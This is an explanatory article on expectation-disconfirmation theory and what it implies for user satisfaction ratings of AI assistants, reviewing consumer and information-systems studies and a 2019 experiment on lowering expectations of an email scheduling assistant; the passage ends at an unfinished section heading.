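# Expectation-disconfirmation theory and satisfaction ratings of AI assistants

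## Expectations, disconfirmation and the ratings AI assistants receive

According to expectation-disconfirmation theory, which comes from marketing research, customers' satisfaction with a product depends on how good it was and on how it compared with their expectations. A traveller who expects a hard bed at a cheap hotel and finds a comfortable one may leave happier than a traveller who slept just as well in a hotel that promised luxury.

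The marketing scholar Richard Oliver set out the theory in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), which models satisfaction as a function of a person's expectation and how events confirmed or disconfirmed it. He tested the model in a field study of flu vaccination. Other researchers have since applied it to restaurants, car buying, city services and mobile banking.

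The theory matters for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude because their makers ask users for ratings, compare models by those ratings and sometimes train new models on them. Each new model can also change what users expect from the next answer. If expectations affect ratings, this year's scores may not be comparable with scores from two years ago. Two claims about this effect are special cases of one equation. The strong claim is that ratings measure only the gap between experience and expectation, so an assistant could improve for years while its ratings stayed flat. The weaker claim is that expectations shift ratings somewhat, but ratings depend mostly on quality.

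### The four constructs

Expectation (E) is what a person, before using a product, predicts it will do. Perceived performance (P) is how well the person thinks the product did. It can differ from measured quality. For example, someone who cannot check a legal citation may think highly of an answer that got the citation wrong. Disconfirmation (D) is the gap between perceived performance and expectation, and is positive when the product does better than expected and negative when it does worse. Satisfaction (S) is the person's overall verdict.

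Expectation in this sense is a forecast, which is easily confused with what a person wants or feels entitled to. In his dissertation, *Parallel Processing of Satisfaction Formation*, Mackoy (1994) cites an early scheme with four levels a customer might have in mind: the ideal, the expected, the tolerable and the deserved. He also points out that service-quality researchers often use "expectations" for what customers think a provider *should* offer, which is a want.

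Confirmed expectations don't satisfy people who expected something bad. A patient who correctly predicts an hour's wait is still annoyed by it. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory*, an entry in a reference site on theories for information-systems research, traces a major debate in marketing to this problem and lists other standards of comparison that researchers have proposed: desires, ideals, equity and past experience with a product or brand.

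A fair amount of evidence suggests that people's desires affect their satisfaction. In a 1993 camera experiment that Mackoy reviews, satisfaction depended on how well the camera matched people's desires, and disconfirmed expectations had no significant effect. Mackoy himself asked voters in the 1992 US presidential election what share of the popular vote they expected each candidate to get and, separately, how strongly they wanted each result. Desires had the larger effect on satisfaction. So a user may predict an AI assistant's performance accurately and still become harder to please, because she has come to want more from it.

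### Assimilation against contrast

A linear version of the theory is

S = b0 + b1·E + b2·P + b3·D

where b0 is a constant, b1 is the direct pull of the expectation on the verdict, b2 is the effect of performance itself, and b3 is the effect of the gap. Not every version includes all of these terms. Oliver discussed a simpler model without performance and a fuller one with it, and according to Newcastle University's review of the theory the fuller one explains satisfaction better.

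If D is simply P − E, the equation becomes

S = b0 + (b1 − b3)·E + (b2 + b3)·P

Expectation now appears once, with b1 and b3 acting in opposite directions. The b1 part is assimilation, in which judgments drift towards the prior expectation, so high expectations raise ratings. The b3 part is contrast, in which judgments move away from the prior expectation, so high expectations lower ratings when the product falls short. Hype therefore helps a product's ratings if b1 is larger and hurts them if b3 is larger.

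With the invented values b1 = 0.2, b2 = 0.5 and b3 = 0.4, and no constant, S = 0.9P − 0.2E. Contrast outweighs assimilation, so a company could raise its ratings by promising less. But it would have to lower expectations by 4.5 points to gain as much as it would from improving performance by one point. Suppose one user expects 8 and gets 7, while another expects 5 and gets 6. The disappointed user's satisfaction is 6.3 − 1.6 = 4.7, and the pleasantly surprised user's is 5.4 − 1.0 = 4.4. The disappointed user is still more satisfied because their product performed better.

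The strong claim holds only if b1 and b2 are zero, so that S = b3·D. The two users' satisfaction scores are then −0.4 and +0.4, and the worse product gets the higher score. The consumer literature gives little support for such coefficients. In all but four of the studies in Mackoy's review that tested the direct effect of perceived performance on satisfaction, it was the largest direct effect.

Expectations can also act earlier, by changing perceived performance. Mackoy describes four rival accounts that the marketing researcher Rolph Anderson compared in 1973. People might shift their perception towards what they expected (assimilation) or exaggerate the difference (contrast). They might react badly to any surprise, good or bad. Or they might assimilate small differences and exaggerate large ones. Anderson's experiment supported the last account, called assimilation-contrast theory. Most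 of the few other studies designed to test such accounts found assimilation.

A small amount of assimilation at this stage can reverse the net effect of expectations on ratings. Let Q be measured quality, and suppose perceived performance is 80% quality and 20% expectation: P = 0.8Q + 0.2E. The worked equation then becomes S = 0.72Q − 0.02E, so expectations have almost no net effect. With 30% expectation, S = 0.63Q + 0.07E, and high expectations raise ratings. Newcastle University's review suggests that people may rely more on their initial expectations when a technology is complex and its performance is hard to evaluate. That would fit many of the questions people ask an assistant, but not all, since code either runs or fails whatever the user expected.

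### Why the gap is hard to estimate

Difference scores, the obvious way to measure disconfirmation, cause several problems. Researchers calculate them by subtracting people's ratings of what they expect from their ratings of what they got.

One of them is algebraic. If D is exactly P − E, the equation has three slopes but only two separate inputs, so a regression, the usual statistical method for estimating slopes, can recover only b1 − b3 and b2 + b3. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 for b1, b2 and b3 fit any set of data exactly as well as 0, 0.7 and 0.2. The second set has no direct assimilation, but no one could distinguish it from the first, however many before-and-after ratings they collected.

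Difference scores are also noisy. People who expect a lot also tend to rate performance highly, so subtraction removes much of what the two ratings share and keeps the random error in both. When both ratings vary equally and have the same reliability r, and the correlation between them is c, the standard formula for the reliability of the difference is (r − c)/(1 − c). Two fairly reliable ratings, with r = 0.8 and c = 0.6, give a difference with a reliability of only 0.5. Peter, Churchill and Brown (1993), in *Caution in the Use of Difference Scores in Consumer Research*, also describe problems of spurious correlation and restricted variance. For instance, a person who expects 7 on a seven-point scale cannot have a positive difference score. They conclude that consumer researchers should generally avoid difference scores.

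Using a difference score by itself also means treating its two components as having equal and opposite effects (*Difference Scores versus Direct Effects in Service Quality Measurement*, 2002). In the worked example the effects are 0.9 and −0.2, so using D alone would misdescribe both.

Some papers defend the reliability of difference scores. *A Reassessment of the Reliability of Difference Scores* disputes an earlier finding that disconfirmation scores are very unreliable and reports reasonably good reliability in its own example. *The Reliability of Difference Scores* attributes part of their bad reputation to unrealistic assumptions in the classical formula. Better reliability does not solve the algebraic problem, because even perfectly reliable ratings of E and P cannot separate the slopes for E, P and their difference.

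Researchers usually avoid this problem by asking people directly whether the product was better or worse than they expected. The answer is not an exact difference between the performance and expectation ratings, so expectations, performance and disconfirmation can all go into one regression. Mackoy found that these direct measures generally worked better than difference scores. He also noticed that difference scores had related strongly to satisfaction only in studies without a separate term for performance, which suggests that they were capturing the effect of performance. The drawback of the direct question is that people answer it from memory after use, and may have adjusted their recollection of what they expected to fit what they got.

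### When expectations move

So far E has been a fixed number that a customer brings to a purchase. Newcastle University's review lists this among the criticisms of the theory, since expectations go on changing with knowledge and experience. For an assistant that someone uses every day, the criticism is a serious one. A simple rule lets expectations learn:

E(t+1) = E(t) + a·(P(t) − E(t))

In each period, people's expectation moves a fraction a of the way toward the latest performance. If a = 0, the expectation never changes, and if a = 1, people expect exactly what they got last time.

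Now let performance improve by a steady amount g every period. Over one period performance rises by g and the expectation rises by a times the current gap, so the new gap is

D(t+1) = (1 − a)·D(t) + g

The gap D settles at g/a. With g = 2 and a = 0.5, a gap that starts at zero goes to 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and on towards 4. The settled gap depends on how fast the product is improving, not on how good it is. If the pace of improvement then halves to g = 1, the gap falls from 4 to 3, 2.5, 2.25 and on towards 2. In each of those periods, the product gets better but the pleasant surprise gets smaller. Under the strong claim that only the gap counts, users' satisfaction would fall throughout.

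AI companies often keep an older model available after releasing its successor. If the older model is frozen, meaning that its maker does not change it after release, its performance stays the same while other models improve. If users' expectations follow the whole category, they keep rising by g each period, and the frozen model's gap shrinks by the same amount. The table starts with a model whose performance is 50 and whose users have a settled expectation of 46, and it calculates satisfaction as S = 0.9P − 0.2E.

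| Period | Expectation | Newest model: performance | Newest model: gap | Newest model: S | Frozen model: performance | Frozen model: gap | Frozen model: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 50 | 4 | 35.8 | 50 | 4 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 48 | 52 | 4 | 37.2 | 50 | 2 | 35.4 |
| 2 | 50 | 54 | 4 | 38.6 | 50 | 0 | 35.0 |
| 3 | 52 | 56 | 4 | 40.0 | 50 | −2 | 34.6 |

The frozen model's gap falls from 4 to 2, 0 and then −2, although the model does not change. If only the gap counted, satisfaction with the newest model would stay flat and satisfaction with the frozen one would fall steeply. With the worked coefficients, satisfaction with the newest model rises by 1.4 a period and satisfaction with the frozen one falls by 0.4. A falling score for an unchanged model therefore fits both claims. Ratings of the newest models are the better test, because under the strong claim they would stay flat while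 quality rises.

The result also depends on whose performance users' expectations follow. If users learned only from the frozen model itself, its gap would halve each period (4, 2, 1, 0.5) as the novelty wore off, but it would never turn negative. The two accounts give the same gap in the first period and differ only afterwards, so short records cannot distinguish them.

### Where a category-wide standard comes from

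The idea that people judge things against a moving neutral point is older than expectation-disconfirmation theory. The psychologist Harry Helson developed it from the 1930s onwards as adaptation-level theory. Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces the theory from an explanation of colour vision to general psychology and then to economics. The adaptation level is the level of a stimulus that produces neither a pleasant nor an unpleasant response. Helson took it to be the average of past levels, and thought a person's reaction depends on how far the present level is above or below it. Oliver treated expectations as an adaptation level in his 1980 paper.

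Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, set out the version with a learning rate, which is the same rule as the one for E above. They apply it, with a = 0.5, to an encyclopedia salesman who is used to selling 3 sets a day. From Monday to Sunday he sells 3, 5, 12, 4, 5, 5 and 5 sets, and his adaptation level is 3, 3, 4, 8, 6, 5.5 and 5.25. His sales minus this level, which represents how he feels about the day, are 0, +2, +8, −4, −1, −0.5 and −0.25. Selling 5 sets feels good on Tuesday but bad on Friday, two days after he sold 12.

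Under this rule, the neutral point forms from whatever a person has encountered and counts as the same sort of thing. A person can therefore develop a standard for a whole category, meaning the level an answer must reach before they call it acceptable. Mackoy describes a similar proposal from 1979, in which consumers compare a product with all their salient past outcomes from the same or similar products and update the comparison as they go. He also cites a 1987 restaurant study in which norms for the type of restaurant, or for the best brand, predicted satisfaction better than forecasts for the particular restaurant did, although none of the study's statistical models fitted the data well.

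Frederick and Loewenstein observe that a Christmas bonus probably does not make people less satisfied with their ordinary January salary, because they think of the two separately. By the same reasoning, a better assistant raises the standard for an older one only among people who have used the better one, or heard enough about it, and who think of the two as doing the same job. Raters who cannot see which model wrote an answer have little more to go on than a general idea of what assistants can do.

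Frederick and Loewenstein also collect reasons to distrust the simple rule. A single extreme experience can set the neutral point for decades. For example, memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917 suggest that they felt poor for the rest of their lives. Some things are pleasant even at their average level, so Frederick and Loewenstein add a constant for inherent goodness. The b2·P term in the satisfaction equation plays a similar role, but the strong claim omits it.

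Frederick and Loewenstein cite a proposal that people get used to improvements faster than to deteriorations, which would mean that a in the arithmetic above is larger for gains than for losses. Suppose performance drops once, from 50 to 46, when the expectation is 50. With a = 0.5 the gap goes −4, −2, −1 and the grievance soon fades. With a = 0.1 it goes −4, −3.6, −3.24 and is still there months later. People also anticipate improvements. If users come to expect the next improvement as well as the last one, the steady gap of g/a disappears, and only an improvement larger than usual pleases them.

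### The kinds of rating

Feedback on assistants comes in four main forms. The most familiar is the optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Companies and researchers also run surveys about a single conversation or the product as a whole. In pairwise voting, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such votes on a large scale and hides which models wrote the answers until the person has voted. Finally, analysts, or a model working for them, can infer satisfaction without a rating by looking for thanks, complaints or requests to try again in the user's follow-up messages.

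Thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes and survey scores are absolute ratings, meaning each is a verdict on one answer or product by itself. Inferred signals, such as a complaint in the next message, usually are too, because they concern the answer just given. A choice between two answers is a relative judgment, but some voting sites add a "both are bad" button, and clicking it gives the pair an absolute rating.

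The satisfaction equation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a person reads answers X and Y without knowing which model wrote either, and so has the same expectation for both. Satisfaction with each answer is 0.9P − 0.2E, where P is perceived performance and E is expectation. When the person compares the answers, the E terms cancel, so higher expectations don't change which one they prefer. Expectations still affect whether the person chooses "both are bad", because that option involves comparing each answer with what they expected. They can also affect the preference when the models' names are visible, since a famous name can raise the expectation for one answer and not the other.

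Absolute ratings do not all measure the same thing. Mackoy found that no two of the studies he reviewed had measured satisfaction in the same way, and that they varied in whether they measured satisfaction with the product, the experience or the decision to buy. In his example, a person on holiday in Florida can be happy with the decision to go, unhappy with the cold weather, and happy overall to have got away. A thumbs down may mark one wrong date in an otherwise useful conversation, while a monthly survey reflects the user's general opinion of the company. Wording matters too, since a question about whether an assistant was "better than expected" measures disconfirmation. Scores on that question should level off under steady improvement even if satisfaction is climbing.

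None of these forms of feedback normally includes what the user expected beforehand, so anyone studying the effect of expectations has to infer E from something else, such as the date, the model's name or the user's past ratings. The people who give feedback also change. If newcomers are easier to please than veterans, the average rating rises when many newcomers arrive, even though nobody has changed their mind. In a chart of average ratings, this composition effect can look exactly like a change in the standard.

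## How the theory fared with flu vaccinations, video disc players and prize-winning books

### Flu vaccinations

In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver tested his theory by surveying people before and after flu vaccinations took place. The first survey recorded their expectations. The second asked how events had compared with those expectations and how satisfied they were. People who went without the vaccine could still judge their decision by whether they caught flu. The results supported a model in which both expectations and disconfirmation affect satisfaction, among vaccinated and unvaccinated people alike.

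A vaccine's performance is hard for the recipient to judge, because a vaccine that works leaves nothing to notice. The model that Oliver tested, S = b0 + b1·E + b3·D, had no separate term for performance, and leaving it out changes what the other slopes mean. If D is P − E, then P is E + D, and the full satisfaction equation becomes

S = b0 + (b1 + b2)·E + (b2 + b3)·D

With the earlier invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the slopes are 0.7 for expectation and 0.9 for disconfirmation. Both slopes include the effect of performance, which is strong in that example. A study like Oliver's can therefore find that expectations raise satisfaction even when they lower it for a product of a given quality.

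Under the strong claim, b1 and b2 are both zero, so expectations should have no effect once disconfirmation is in the equation. Oliver's results supported a model in which expectations do have an effect, which counts against the strong claim. We can't tell from these results whether assimilation (b1) or performance (b2) was responsible. The algebra is also only approximate here, because people reported disconfirmation directly.

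### A plant and a video disc player

People ordinarily expect more of good products, so a researcher has to vary expectations and performance independently to separate their effects. Gilbert Churchill and Carol Surprenant did this in *An Investigation into the Determinants of Customer Satisfaction* (1982), an experiment with a plant and a video disc player, which few households owned at the time. For each product, they combined three levels of expectation with three levels of performance to make nine conditions. They then measured expectations, perceived performance, disconfirmation and satisfaction, using several questions for each.

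The results for the plant largely matched the theory, with expectations, performance and disconfirmation all affecting satisfaction. For the player, only performance affected satisfaction. Expectations and performance together influenced how much better or worse than expected people said the player was, but this gap had no effect on their satisfaction. In effect, someone who had expected a superb picture and got a poor one was no less satisfied than someone who had expected a poor one.

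In the equation, b1 and b3 were indistinguishable from zero for the player, leaving S = b0 + b2·P. This is the reverse of the strong claim, and one product for which the gap had no detectable effect is enough to refute that claim as a general law. Gaps can still matter for other products, as the plant results from the same experiment show.

The difference has several plausible explanations, which the experiment can't separate. Anyone can see whether a picture is sharp, so viewers may not have needed their expectations to judge it. They had also only just formed those expectations, about an unfamiliar machine they had not paid for, so they may not have cared much when the expectations turned out to be wrong. Finally, if the three levels of performance were further apart than the three levels of expectation, that alone would make performance explain more of the variation in satisfaction.

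A more recent experiment gave a similar result. Schiebler (2019), in *Advancing Theory of Consumer Satisfaction and Word-of-Mouth*, studied how people who hear about a product from others form expectations, try it and then pass on their own opinion. Satisfaction depended only on the product's quality, not on expectations.

Schiebler analysed the data with polynomial regression, which avoids difference scores. The researcher enters expectation and performance separately, along with their squares and their product:

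S = c0 + c1·E + c2·P + c3·E² + c4·E·P + c5·P²

The fitted equation describes a surface, with satisfaction as its height above each combination of E and P. If satisfaction depended only on the gap, it would be the same wherever E and P were equal, whether both were 2 or both were 9. Expanding a function of the gap, a·(P − E) + d·(P − E)², shows that c1 and c2 must then be equal and opposite, c3 must equal c5, and c4 must be −2 times c3. These restrictions make the strong claim testable. If only quality matters, the first restriction fails, because c2 is positive while c1 is zero.

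### Swedish customers and the cost of falling short

People in experiments rarely spend their own money. In *The Antecedents and Consequences of Customer Satisfaction for Firms*, Anderson and Sullivan (1993) instead analysed a nationally representative survey of 22,300 customers of major products and services in Sweden from 1989 and 1990. Perceived quality and disconfirmation both affected satisfaction. Expectations had no direct effect, which surprised Anderson and Sullivan because the literature often suggested one. Quality that fell short of expectations affected both satisfaction and intentions to buy again more than quality that exceeded them.

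*Cross-Category Variation in Customer Satisfaction and Retention* (Anderson, 1994) reports coefficients from the same Swedish survey programme. This is Eugene Anderson, not the Rolph Anderson who ran the 1973 experiment on assimilation and contrast. Interviewers telephoned recent customers of a particular company, such as a bank, airline, car maker or supermarket. The customers rated their expectations, the quality they got for the price, and their satisfaction on 10-point scales. They also rated how far the product had exceeded or fallen short of their expectations. Anderson's equation had separate terms for shortfalls and gains, and he estimated it for each firm in each year and averaged the results.

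Each extra point of quality went with 0.45 more points of satisfaction. Falling one point short of expectations went with 0.22 fewer points of satisfaction, and exceeding them by one point went with only 0.08 more. Anderson describes the effect of expectations themselves as positive but smaller than that of quality, and the survey's average scores imply a coefficient of about 0.1. This is close to the result of the 1993 paper, which found no direct effect. Together, the four variables explained about half of the variation in satisfaction.

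Suppose, for simplicity, that a one-point change in quality or expectations changes the reported gap by one point. For a product that falls short of expectations, improving quality by a point raises satisfaction by 0.45 + 0.22 = 0.67. Lowering expectations by a point raises it by only 0.22 − 0.1 = 0.12, less than a fifth as much. For a product that already exceeds expectations, lowering them does not raise satisfaction, because the 0.1 lost through lower expectations roughly cancels the 0.08 gained from a bigger surprise.

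Anderson links the asymmetry to prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that losses weigh more than equal gains. Inconsistency therefore lowers satisfaction even when expectations are right on average. If a service alternates between two points above expectations and two points below, the effects are +0.16 and −0.44, an average of −0.14. A service that always exactly meets expectations avoids this loss. The asymmetry also limits how much a company can gain by surprising its customers, since a product that stays four points above expectations gains only 0.32 points in satisfaction.

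Anderson and Sullivan's model also explains why expectations would matter in some cases and not in others. In the model, a customer starts with a range of quality that she thinks likely. If her experience falls within that range, she takes the quality to be what she expected, and her satisfaction mainly reflects her expectations. If it falls outside, she notices a discrepancy, and her satisfaction depends on the quality she perceived and the size of the gap. For example, a customer who expects a 7 and regards anything from 6 to 8 as normal would treat a 6.5 as a 7, but a 4 as a disappointment of three points.

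People with more expertise or a greater interest in the product have a narrower range, so they notice discrepancies that others miss. Products whose quality varies a lot, or is easy to judge, also produce more discrepancies. In the 1993 survey, disconfirmation was more likely when quality was easy to evaluate, as predicted. Frequent use can reduce discrepancies, as Anderson predicts that regular customers will have accurate expectations and will have dropped the products they dislike.

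The Swedish data have a serious weakness: people stated their "pre-purchase" expectations after they had bought the product, in the same interview as everything else. The correlations suggest that this mattered. If D were exactly P − E, people with higher expectations would tend to report smaller gains. Instead they reported larger gains, with a correlation of 0.33, and according to Anderson, smaller shortfalls. Customers who liked a product may have given high marks to every favourable question, including the one about what they had expected. Measuring people both before and after, as Oliver's study did, protects against this problem.

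In Anderson's estimates from the survey, one more point of satisfaction went with a 0.58-point higher stated likelihood of buying again. Anderson and Sullivan found that this likelihood depended less on satisfaction at firms that already provided high satisfaction. They took this as a sign that a good reputation protects a firm from short-term lapses.

### What meta-analyses add

In *Customer Satisfaction*, Szymanski and Henard (2001) later pooled the results of many studies and found that equity (a customer's sense of having been treated fairly) and disconfirmation had the strongest average relationships with satisfaction. That seems to favour a gap-based theory, but these are relationships between answers to survey questions, and two answers can be closely related because they express the same opinion.

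Schiebler's own meta-analysis raises this difficulty, because it found disconfirmation and satisfaction so strongly related that they were hardly distinct. A diner who enjoyed a meal will say both that she was satisfied and that it was better than expected. If the second answer mostly repeats the first, its correlation with satisfaction reveals little about what caused the satisfaction.

The same meta-analysis found that people with higher expectations were more satisfied, which Schiebler interprets as assimilation. He concludes that perceived performance influences satisfaction most, but that expectations matter too. Schiebler, Lee and Brodbeck (2025) published this work as *Expectancy-disconfirmation and consumer satisfaction*.

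A positive relationship between expectations and satisfaction is weaker evidence of assimilation than it looks, because expectations are partly accurate forecasts. In the worked equation S = 0.9P − 0.2E, contrast outweighs assimilation, so raising someone's expectation of the same product would make them less satisfied. But suppose E and P have the same variance and a correlation of 0.31, the figure for expectations and quality in Anderson's survey. The covariance of expectation with satisfaction, divided by the variance of E, is then 0.9 × 0.31 − 0.2 = 0.08, which is slightly positive. It is positive whenever the correlation between E and P is above 0.22. Experiments that assign expectations at random avoid this problem, which is one reason to give weight to the player study and Schiebler's experiment, even though there are only two of them.

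Mackoy's election survey supported his hypothesis that the alternative people reject continues to affect their satisfaction after they choose. If the same holds for products, news about a rival product can change a customer's opinion of the one they chose. He also found that dissatisfied people thought more extensively about the outcome than satisfied people did, so a single equation may not describe both groups equally well.

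### Books that won prizes

It is hard to separate the effects of expectations and quality in surveys because both differ between products. Researchers can get around this by studying a product that stays the same while its reputation suddenly improves, such as a novel that wins a literary prize.

Kovács and Sharkey (2014), in *The Paradox of Publicity*, compared reader reviews on Goodreads of 64 English-language books that had won or been shortlisted for prestigious awards between 2007 and 2011. The study covered 38,817 reviews, according to Flood (2014) in *Literary Prizes Make Books Less Popular, Study Finds*. Each of the 32 winners was paired with a similar shortlisted book that lost, to show how ratings change over time without the prize. Readers judged the winners more harshly after the award.

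Disappointment is one explanation, since people who buy a prize-winner expect something exceptional. But a prize also changes who reads the book. A reader who normally prefers thrillers may pick up a slow literary novel because it won, and dislike it just as she would have without the prize. The average rating then falls because the mix of readers has changed.

Kovács and Sharkey investigated this with predicted ratings, which estimate how much a book's readers are likely to enjoy it. If winning and losing books attract the same kinds of reader, their predicted ratings should be the same. According to the press release carried by Science 2.0, the ratings were equivalent before the announcement, but the winners' were lower afterwards. Sharkey described this as direct evidence that prizes attract readers who wouldn't normally read and like that type of book.

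Chicago Booth, the business school where Sharkey worked, reports her finding that the negative effect of winning a prize disappeared once the researchers accounted for changing reader tastes and the book's growing popularity. On this evidence, the drop in ratings does not support the contrast effect.

Two features of the design could still hide some disappointment. The losing books in the comparison had been shortlisted, which is itself an honour, so they had raised expectations too. The study therefore measures only the added effect of winning, which may be smaller than the full effect of an award. Accounting for popularity may also remove part of the effect. Readers expect more from a novel they see everywhere, so a prize could raise expectations partly by making a book more popular.

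### Films with Academy Award nominations

Michelangelo Rossi, an economist who studies online ratings, became interested in the same question after watching *La La Land*, a musical with 14 Academy Award nominations. He and his future wife felt let down by it, according to *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (2026), an article by HEC Paris, the French business school where he works. Rossi told the school that there were two possible reasons why people like them would rate the film lower. The nominations might have raised their hopes too far, or might have drawn in people who don't like musicals and would not otherwise have gone.

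Rossi (2021), in *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, examined this with about 20 million film ratings that 138,493 users gave between 1995 and 2015 on MovieLens, a site run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. Users rate films from half a star to five stars and get recommendations based on their ratings. Films suit this test because a film doesn't change after its nomination, and cinemas don't charge more for nominated films, so a higher price can't explain lower ratings.

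Rossi first compared nominated films with others over the same period, which controls for changes that affect all films, such as users rating more harshly over the years. This doesn't remove the composition effect, because a nomination brings new viewers only to the nominated film.

He therefore paired each nominated film with a similar film of the same genre that had no nomination, and used the difference between the same person's ratings of the two. Suppose a generous user gives the pair 4.5 and 4 stars, and a harsh user gives them 3.5 and 3. The difference is half a star for both, so adding more harsh users doesn't change the average difference. Matching by genre also helps because people who dislike musicals, for example, are likely to give both films low ratings. Rossi claims only that this reduces the effect of selection. Ratings of nominated films still fell in the thirty days after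 nomination, by more than 5% of the premium they had over other films.

The published version of *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, which Rossi wrote with Felix Schleef, covers ratings from 1995 to 2019 and matches users more precisely. An algorithm uses the films each user rated before the nominations to produce a list of numbers that summarises their taste. Rossi and Schleef then compared users who rated a film after its nomination with users of similar taste who had rated it before. Those who rated it after the nomination gave lower ratings, by more than 7% of the gap between nominated and other films before nomination.

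The averages give an idea of the size. The figures for nominated films come from HEC Paris, and those for other films come from Rossi and Schleef's appendix.

| Films | Average rating before nominations | Average rating after nominations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominated | 3.841 | 3.697 | −0.144 |
| Not nominated | 3.182 | 3.213 | +0.031 |

The gap before nomination was 0.66 stars, so the matched estimate of 7% is about 0.05 stars. HEC Paris gives the effect of nominations as 0.144 stars, about three times as large, but that is the raw fall in the average, which includes the change in who was watching. The comparison is rough, since the averages cover all available ratings and the matched estimate covers a short period after the nominations, but it suggests that most of the fall came from the change in audience.

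Even when viewers are matched on taste, those who saw a film early may have been keener on that film, which could explain some of the 0.05 stars. Rossi and Schleef also didn't ask viewers what they had expected, so they had to infer disappointment from what users wrote on MovieLens and the film database IMDb. They concluded that disappointment explained the fall better than loss of interest, worse viewing conditions or a snobbish dislike of popular films.

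The effect was greatest among less experienced users, which fits the idea that people who see few films rely more on awards to decide what to expect. The pattern could be different when expectations come from a person's own experience. Rossi cites a 2019 study in which expert users watched better films but gave lower ratings because they expected more.

These results support the weaker claim about expectations and contradict the strong one. Nominated films still scored almost half a star above other films after nomination, although viewers had been told to expect more of them. Quality doesn't account for all of that advantage, since Rossi found that nominated films also attracted users who gave higher ratings in general. But that difference between users was only about 0.14 stars in his 2021 data, too small to explain the whole advantage.

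### Continued use of software

Software users repeatedly decide whether to keep using a product, unlike customers who buy a camera or a novel once. Anol Bhattacherjee adapted the theory to this situation in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001), based on a survey of online banking users. He replaced expectations before use with perceived usefulness, which is how useful people thought the service was after trying it. In his model, confirmation is how far their experience met their expectations.

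Confirmation affected both perceived usefulness and satisfaction. Perceived usefulness also affected satisfaction, and both affected whether people intended to continue. So a disappointing start can make people less satisfied and also make them think the service is less useful. Like the Swedish survey, however, Bhattacherjee's asked people to look back. It also measured what they intended to do, and it covered current users, so it couldn't include anyone who had already given up out of disappointment.

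Susan Brown, Viswanath Venkatesh and Sandeep Goyal addressed the first of these problems in *Expectation Confirmation in Information Systems Research* (2014). They collected data from 1,113 participants twice, so they could compare how useful people had expected a system to be with how useful they later found it. They then used polynomial regression to test six models against one another. One model assumes that only expectations matter. Another assumes that only experiences matter, which fitted the results for the video disc player. The other four were the accounts that Rolph Anderson had compared in 1973.

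The assimilation-contrast model fitted best, as it had in Anderson's experiment. Under this model, promising slightly more than a product delivers should raise its ratings, while promising far more should lower them. The linear equation can't represent this change in direction.

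## Two experiments on lowering expectations of an assistant, 2019 and 2020

The software studies above measured people's existing expectations. In 2019 and 2020, two research teams instead changed what people expected of an AI assistant before letting them use it. Both experiments predate assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT. The first used a program that looks for meeting requests in email. In the second, people thought they were chatting with a bot, but a human was typing the replies. In both, researchers could change how they described the assistant without changing how well it worked.

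### An email assistant that was right half the time

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI*, built a "Scheduling Assistant" into a copy of the Outlook inbox. The assistant highlighted sentences that looked like meeting requests, and clicking on one opened a shortcut to add the meeting to a calendar. In a pretest, people expected it to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers set its accuracy at 50% so that it would disappoint most users.

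Two versions of the assistant each classified 10 of 20 emails correctly but made different mistakes. The eager version wrongly highlighted eight emails and missed two real requests, while the cautious version wrongly highlighted two and missed eight. These counts imply that the inboxes differed too, with 13 requests in the cautious version and only seven in the eager one. People with the cautious version therefore had more meetings to arrange and less help with them.

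The team tried three ways of adjusting expectations before use:

- A gauge told people that the assistant was right 50% of the time.
- An explanation listed four example sentences, with the assistant's decision about each.
- A slider let people choose between fewer detections, with some requests missed, and more detections, with some false alarms.

A first study recruited 150 people and kept 116 who passed an attention check. It tested whether the techniques worked as intended, without asking anyone to do a full task. People who saw the gauge, which displayed 50%, expected an accuracy of about 68%, compared with 79% for those who didn't see it. The explanation made people feel that they understood the assistant better, and the slider made them feel more in control.

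In the second study, 400 new participants (325 after attention checks) worked through the 20 emails and then rated the assistant. They judged the eager version about 71% accurate and the cautious version about 58%, though both were right half the time. The eager version also scored higher on acceptance, the average of five questions on topics such as future use and helpfulness (5.65 against 5.12 on a seven-point scale). The researchers had predicted the opposite. Their explanation is that users can ignore a false highlight, but must notice a missed request and schedule the meeting by hand. Perceived performance depended on how much trouble the errors caused as well as how many there were.

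Adjusting expectations helped only with the cautious version. People who had seen one of the three techniques rated their satisfaction with it 4.43 on average, compared with 3.86 for people who had seen none, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Acceptance after use was 5.23 for the first group and 4.56 for the second. With the eager version, the techniques made no significant difference to either measure, and the averages were slightly lower with them.

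Acceptance of the cautious version fell during use in every group, so the techniques reduced disappointment but did not create enthusiasm. Acceptance fell by 0.81 points without preparation, 0.29 with the gauge and 0.17 with the slider. The explanation made no significant difference.

The gauge gives the clearest evidence of contrast, because it lowered expected accuracy directly. If it lowered expectations as much in the second study as in the first, each 10-percentage-point drop in expected accuracy raised acceptance by about 0.45 points. But only 16 people tried the gauge alone with the cautious version, and the gauge's effect was weakly significant. The slider had a larger effect, but it was meant to give people a sense of control, so some of the benefit may have nothing to do with disconfirmation.

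The difference between the versions fits Anderson's Swedish finding that falling short of expectations affects satisfaction more than exceeding them. The eager version seemed almost as accurate as people had expected, so lowering expectations could prevent little disappointment, whereas the cautious version fell well short. In a linear equation, a given cut in expectations changes satisfaction by the same amount whatever the performance, so such an equation can't produce this pattern.

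Performance also mattered. Among people who had no preparation, satisfaction was 5.85 with the eager version and 3.86 with the cautious one. Some of that difference may have arisen because the 21 people in the eager group were more favourable before they started. Kocielnik and colleagues dropped the combinations of techniques from the analysis because those groups had also started with different levels of acceptance.

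### A chatbot described as a toddler or a professional

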